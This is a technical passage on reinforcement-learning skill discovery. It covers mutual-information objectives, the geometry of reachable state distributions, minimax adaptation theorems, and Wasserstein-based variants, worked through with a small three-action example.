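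Including actions fails here because it adds skills at the corners of a different polytope, the set of distributions over state-action pairs. Two of these corners can give the same state distribution, and a corner can also give a state distribution in the interior of the reachable set. For example, if two actions have identical effects, an observer who sees the actions can distinguish a skill that uses one from a skill that uses the other. Both skills visit the same states equally often, so having the second doesn't help with a reward based on states.

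Eysenbach and colleagues also rule out a simple method that doesn't use mutual information. It trains one policy for each pair of a state and an action, rewarding the policy for taking that action in that state. Their counterexample has three states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.5 and a uniform choice of starting state. A later task rewards the agent for being in state 1 or state 2, so the best policy stays in whichever of the two it is in. None of the policies does this, because each one is trained to repeat a single transition.

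The analysis assumes that each skill can be any policy, independent of the others. In practice, one neural network produces all the skills and may be unable to represent some policies. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this could leave holes in the reachable set or break it into separate pieces. The splitting argument would then no longer apply everywhere, because the components of a mixed skill might not be available. They leave open whether real agents learn fewer distinct skills than the bound allows.

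### Searching for the remaining vertices

When Eysenbach and colleagues posed the vertex discovery problem, they knew of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly. *Task Adaptation from Skills* proposes one, called PWSEP, that finds every vertex in theory. It replaces KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. Each new skill zᵢ maximises its distance from the nearest mixture of the skills already found:

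PWSEP(i) = min_λ W(p(·|zᵢ), Σⱼ λⱼ p(·|zⱼ))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, and the weights λⱼ are non-negative and add up to one.

In the three-action environment, suppose that the distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must be moved between states to turn one into the other, and that the agent already has skill A. B is 0.70 from A and C is 0.48 from A, so the agent learns B next. The mixture of A and B nearest to C is their midpoint, and turning C into it requires moving 0.26 of the probability out of state 3. Every other point in the triangle is closer than C to the edge between A and B, so the agent learns C third. Every reachable distribution is then a mixture of A, B and C, so none is any distance from the mixtures of learned skills, and the search ends.

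C succeeds here because the algorithm compares each candidate with mixtures of earlier skills instead of with a single average. A skill can now be close to the average as long as it lies outside the region that the earlier skills span, and an undiscovered vertex always does. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes such distance-based rewards as encouraging skills, in practice, to visit parts of the state space that other skills have not covered.

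Each round adds one skill, so an environment with a million vertices needs about a million rounds, each of which involves training a policy and estimating distances between state distributions. An agent can find every vertex in principle, but in a large environment it can learn only a small selection. Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, although they include some empirical examples.

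## What are these skills good for if some vertices are missing?

An agent that only picks the best of its learned skills will do badly on some later tasks, because the behaviour those tasks require may lie at a vertex that no skill occupies. The skills are more useful together because, under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, their average state distribution is the best starting point for learning an unknown task with a worst-case reward.

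### Picking the best learned skill

In the three-action environment, the optimal skills leave out C, the best policy for a reward in state 3. How much this matters depends on the tasks. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, C is the best policy for about 18% of tasks. Averaged over all tasks, an agent with only A and B earns 91% of the reward it would earn with all three skills.

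The loss may be greater in larger environments, where the vertices can far outnumber the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that an agent searching only among its skills will perform suboptimally on many reward functions.

### The centre of the reachable set

The case for the average state distribution rests on an identity that Eysenbach and colleagues take from a textbook on information theory:

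max I(S;Z) = min_q max_u D(u‖q)

On the left side, the agent chooses its skills and their prior. On the right side, u is any reachable state distribution and q is a candidate starting point. The highest possible mutual information therefore equals the distance from q to the farthest reachable distribution, when q is chosen to make that distance as small as possible.

To see why, take any set of skills with average p and any distribution q. The average distance from the skills to q splits into two parts:

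Σ_z p(z) D(p(·|z)‖q) = I(S;Z) + D(p‖q)

The farthest reachable distribution is at least as far from q as the skills are on average, so its distance is at least I(S;Z) for any q. If the skills are optimal and q is their average p, the equal-distance condition ensures that no reachable distribution is farther than I(S;Z) from q, so this q minimizes the distance to the farthest one. Any other q makes that distance larger, because D(p‖q) is then positive.

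The table compares four starting points in the three-action environment. Only the distances to vertices matter, because a mixture is never farther from q than its farthest component.

| Starting distribution | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 bits | 2.100 bits | 0.779 bits | 2.100 bits |
| Half A, half B | 0.447 bits | 0.447 bits | 0.350 bits | 0.447 bits |
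| A third each of A, B and C | 0.488 bits | 0.488 bits | 0.120 bits | 0.488 bits |
| Equal time in every state | 0.663 bits | 0.663 bits | 0.002 bits | 0.663 bits |

The optimal average in the second row contains none of C, yet it has the smallest distance to the reachable distribution farthest from it. Adding C increases that distance, and spreading the average evenly over the states increases it more. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also pulls their average towards whichever reachable distribution is farthest from it.

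### The best start against a worst-case reward

Eysenbach and colleagues turn this identity into a statement about later tasks. An agent starts with state distribution q, learns the reward r, and moves to a new reachable distribution u. Its cost is

cost(q,r) = min_u { [max_u′ Σ_s u′(s) r(s) − Σ_s u(s) r(s)] + D(u‖q) }

The part in square brackets is the regret, the reward the agent misses by not using the best policy for the task. The divergence penalises the agent for moving far from its start. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest reading this penalty either as the effort of learning new behaviour or as protection against overfitting to a few noisy rewards.

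Their theorem concerns the worst possible reward:

min_q max_r cost(q,r) = max I(S;Z)

The best q is the average state distribution of the optimal skills. The proof needs an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

The upper bound holds because the agent can always move to the optimal distribution for the task. Its regret is then zero, leaving only the divergence, which cannot exceed the distance from q to the farthest reachable distribution.

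For the lower bound, call that farthest distribution f and let an adversary choose the reward

r(s) = log [f(s)/q(s)]

The best policy earns at least as much as f, whose expected reward is D(f‖q). If the agent moves to u, its cost is therefore at least

D(f‖q) − Σ_s u(s) log [f(s)/q(s)] + D(u‖q) = D(f‖q) + D(u‖f)

The last divergence is never negative, so no choice of u brings the cost below D(f‖q). If f never visits some state that q visits, the logarithm at that state is minus infinity, but the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the bound by using a large finite penalty there.

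The two bounds agree, so the worst-case cost of starting at q is exactly the distance to the farthest reachable distribution. By the identity above, the optimal average minimises this distance, and the minimum equals the maximum mutual information.

Eysenbach and colleagues' proof uses calculus to find the agent's best response, a distribution proportional to q(s) exp(r(s)), but does not show that some policy can produce this distribution. The two-bound argument reaches the same conclusion without this gap.

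In the three-action environment, the agent starts from the half-and-half average of A and B. One worst-case reward is about 0.83 in state 1, −2.17 in state 2 and zero in state 3, using base-2 logarithms. The agent can stay where it is, with a regret of 1.05, or move to A, with a divergence of 0.447 bits. By the formula above, every compromise has a higher total of regret and divergence than moving to A. For a task whose best policy is C, the lowest total is never more than 0.350 bits, because the agent can move to C.

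The agent can start from the average without a new policy by drawing a skill from the prior at the beginning of each episode and running it. The result also doesn't depend on how reward converts into bits, because doubling the weight on the divergence doubles the worst-case penalty for every starting point and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent adapts by changing its state distribution directly. The penalty for adapting depends on how far that distribution moves, not on how hard the new behaviour is to find. Eysenbach and colleagues equate this with one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by the change in a distribution instead of the change in parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters and has to discover by trial and error which states the new policy visits.

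The two kinds of distance can differ greatly. Suppose an agent reaches a fork at the start of an episode and spends the rest of the episode in the branch it chose. Switching from always turning left to always turning right changes its action in one state, but the KL divergence between the two state distributions is infinite.

The theorem also concerns the worst-case reward, which may be nothing like the tasks an agent actually faces. If the designer knew that the task would reward state 3, the best start would be C. If the rewards came from the bell curves described earlier and the agent always moved to the best vertex, the start that required the least adaptation on average would mix A, B and C in the proportions 41%, 41% and 18%, which is how often each is the best policy. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast their result with meta-learning, which usually prepares an agent to perform well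 on average over a known range of tasks.

The guarantee also assumes exact optimisation, with true probabilities, a free choice of prior and as many skills as the optimum requires. Having too few skills can break it even if the other conditions hold. For instance, with the four single-cell skills on the 16-cell grid, the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

Finally, the policy class must be able to represent every vertex. If the network that produces the skills cannot, the optimal skills among those it can represent could have a different average, and the proof would no longer cover policies it cannot represent.

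The original methods depart from these assumptions in several places:

| | VIC with explicit options | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in the mutual information | Final state, given the first | Every visited state | Next state, given the current one |
| Additional reward | None | Random actions | None |
| Skill prior | Fixed or learned | Fixed | Fixed |
| Source of probabilities | Trained classifier | Trained classifier | Trained model of state changes |
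| Policy | One model for all skills | One model for all skills | One model for all skills |

DIAYN comes closest to the theorem's objective, but its bonus for random actions changes the optimum. For VIC, a similar theorem would hold for tasks that reward only the final state, because an agent can also mix final-state distributions by tossing a coin at the start. That theorem would still require an exact optimum. DADS maximises a different quantity, so its optimal skills need not have the best average even with perfect models.

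DIAYN and DADS also use their skills differently from the agent in the theorem, so the quantity that the theorem minimises does not apply to either method. Eysenbach and colleagues meant DIAYN's skills to make a later, supervised stage of training easier, but according to Yang and colleagues, DIAYN begins that stage from one of the skills instead of their average. DADS usually plans a sequence of skills without further training.

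All of this holds for both the forward and reverse forms, because the exact objective has the same optimal skills and the same average under both. Changing the weights of the terms, however, moves the average. If the objective is H(S) − 0.5 H(S|Z), the optimal agent in the three-action environment gains the missing vertex and uses C about 28% of the time. But the farthest distribution then lies 0.477 bits from the average instead of 0.447, so the agent is somewhat less protected against the worst task.

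### Starting from one learned skill

Yang and colleagues argue that a useful theory should describe agents that start from a learned skill, since most practical methods do so. They define the worst-case adaptation cost as

WAC = max_r min_z D(p(·|z)‖u_r)

where u_r is the optimal state distribution for reward r. The agent starts from the skill closest to this target, and the cost is its distance from the target for the most awkward task. The divergence runs from the start to the target, whereas in Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem it runs from the target to the start.

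In the three-action environment, if an agent has skills A and B, its closest skill is 0 bits from the best policy when that policy is A or B, and 0.705 bits away when it is C. Measured in the same direction, the average of A and B is 0.603 bits from A or B and 0.258 bits from C. Starting from a skill is therefore better when the best policy is A or B, as long as the agent can tell which skill is closest, but it puts the agent farther from the missing vertex, C.

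Maximising mutual information doesn't ensure a good set of starting skills. In the five-vertex example described earlier, one optimal set contains two skills with nearly the same state distribution. To distinguish such sets, Yang and colleagues introduce a measure called LSEPIN:

LSEPIN = min_z I(S;1_z)

The variable 1_z records only whether skill z is running, so LSEPIN is high if an observer can learn a lot from the state about whether each skill is running, including the least recognisable one. In the three-action environment, two equally likely skills, one at A and one at B, have an LSEPIN of 0.447 bits. With four equally likely skills, two at A and two at B, the mutual information is still 0.447 bits, but LSEPIN falls to 0.145 bits because each skill has a duplicate.

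The link to adaptation uses the same kind of split as the minimax identity. For a given task,

Σ_z p(z) D(p(·|z)‖u_r) = I(S;Z) + D(p‖u_r)

Every optimal set has the same mutual information and the same average p, so this total is also the same. Suppose two optimal sets share a skill z that is farther from the target than any other skill in either set. If one set gives z a higher probability, its remaining skills must be closer to the target on average, and the nearest is at least as close as that average. Yang and colleagues prove that, among such sets, one with a higher I(S;1_z) also has a higher p(z).

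According to their theorem, this lowers the adaptation cost. The proof shows only that it lowers an upper bound on that cost, so the actual distance to the nearest skill could still rise. Extending the argument from one skill to LSEPIN as a whole also requires assuming that every skill matters equally for the worst case. Yang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when there are many states and the targets lie far from the average. They acknowledge that LSEPIN can't help an agent find a vertex such as C, because it chooses only among sets that already maximise mutual information.

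### Replacing KL divergence with transport distance

KL divergence compares probabilities but ignores how far apart the states are. If two skills stay in different cells, the divergence between them is infinite whether the cells are neighbours or at opposite ends of the grid. Yang and colleagues therefore turn to the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability has to move. One of their objectives, WSEP, adds up this distance over all ordered pairs of skills:

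WSEP = Σ_z Σ_{z′≠z} W(p(·|z), p(·|z′))

If any two states are one unit apart, the skills A, B and C in the three-action environment have a WSEP of 3.32, while two copies of A and one of B have a WSEP of 2.80. WSEP is therefore higher when the skills include the vertex that mutual information leaves out. Yang and colleagues give a similar example in which mutual information selects two of three vertices but WSEP selects all three.

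Yang and colleagues also show that WSEP doesn't always find every vertex. If an undiscovered vertex is close to a learned skill, a near-duplicate of a more distant skill can score higher than that vertex. Large distances can also make adaptation harder. On a line of integers, two skills can raise WSEP without limit by moving in opposite directions, which eventually takes both far from any likely task.

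Yang and colleagues also bound the average distance from the missing vertices to their nearest learned skills, but the bound as stated is too strong. It subtracts WSEP multiplied by one less than the number of learned skills, whereas the proof supports subtracting WSEP only once. Suppose the agent has learned three of four vertices that are all one unit apart. The missing vertex is then one unit from its nearest skill. The bound from the proof gives 1, but the stated formula gives −1, which is impossible for a distance.

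Their stronger claim concerns PWSEP, which repeatedly looks for the skill farthest from all mixtures of those already learned. The proof assumes that the Wasserstein distance is strictly convex, meaning that the distance to a mixture of two different distributions is always less than the weighted average of the distances to each. This isn't true in general. Suppose an agent in a three-cell corridor has learned one skill, staying in the middle cell. Staying in the left cell and staying in the right cell are both one unit away from that skill, but so is every mixture of the two, so the search could return a mixture instead of a vertex.

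Yang and colleagues propose a remedy for ties of this kind. The agent temporarily adds the tied skill to the known set, which reduces that skill's distance to zero, and then continues the search until it reaches a vertex. With this step, PWSEP finds every vertex if each search succeeds completely.

Yang and colleagues note that SFOLS, a 2022 method based on successor features, already had this property, but that it may learn many more policies than there are vertices. They show that PWSEP needs only one skill per vertex.

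Yang and colleagues' experiments are small. In a tree-shaped maze, the last skill that PWSEP learned moved away from the others instead of entering an unexplored branch, which they think may be due to a local optimum. On the simulated ant, they compared an untrained agent, DADS, and an agent trained with mutual information and LSEPIN. Performance on later tasks correlated with LSEPIN (0.95), WSEP (0.93) and mutual information (0.92), all measured on the full state. Three agents, one of them untrained, are too few to show that LSEPIN or WSEP predicts success better than mutual information does.

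### From the worst task to the average one

Ji and colleagues extend the geometry by applying the minimax identity separately to each starting state. The set of state distributions reachable from a given state has its own centre and radius. The radius equals the highest mutual information that skills can achieve from that state, which they call the state's potential empowerment. Their proof also covers continuous states, provided the maximum is finite.

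An agent can therefore prepare for an unknown task both by learning skills and by choosing where to wait. In one of Ji and colleagues' grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway gives access to closed areas. An agent that seeks states with a large radius picks up the key and then goes to the middle of the grid, where it has the most distinguishable options.

Ji and colleagues also relate mutual information to the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a state. Each attempt runs a skill from the same start and ends at a random time. If the average state distribution gives a state a probability of 1/4, an agent that draws a new skill for each attempt needs four attempts on average to end there. If one skill gives the state a probability of 1/2, an agent that always uses that skill needs two on average. The log-ratio reward for that skill in that state is 1 bit, which corresponds to halving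 the expected number of attempts.

Their main result on later tasks concerns an agent that picks its best skill and doesn't train any further. Suppose each state's reward comes independently from a bell curve with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of states. The average reward of the best skill then satisfies

E_r[max_z Σ_s p(s|z) r(s)] ≥ I(S;Z) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where the mutual information is in nats. This applies to any set of skills, optimal or not, and requires no adaptation in the space of state distributions. It therefore supports the practice that Eysenbach and colleagues questioned, but only for average performance on this range of tasks.

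The guarantee can be weak. In the three-action environment, skills A and B earn 0.68 on average, while the bound guarantees only 0.15. In small tests by Ji and colleagues, the bound was tighter when the agent had more control over its next state and looser when there were more distinct skills.

A higher bound also doesn't imply a higher reward. If the agent in the three-action environment uses A, B and C equally often, the mutual information falls from 0.447 to 0.366 bits, but the best skill's average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.75. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an agent can reach two places reliably from one starting state and three places less reliably from another. The mutual information is higher from the first state, but the average reward is higher from the second.

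Ji and colleagues prove that, in continuous environments with smooth rewards, mutual information can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing among skills becomes arbitrarily small. Suppose 1,000 skills each stay at a different point, all within one millimetre of each other, and an observer can measure position perfectly. The mutual information is about 10 bits, but if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the rewards of the best and worst skills differ by at most 0.001.

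The guarantee also depends on rewards that treat all states alike. If tasks vary in ways that the skills don't affect, even highly distinguishable skills may be useless. For example, suppose every later task in the three-action environment gives a random reward in state 3 and nothing elsewhere. A and B have the highest mutual information the environment allows, but each spends a tenth of its time in state 3, so choosing between them makes no difference.
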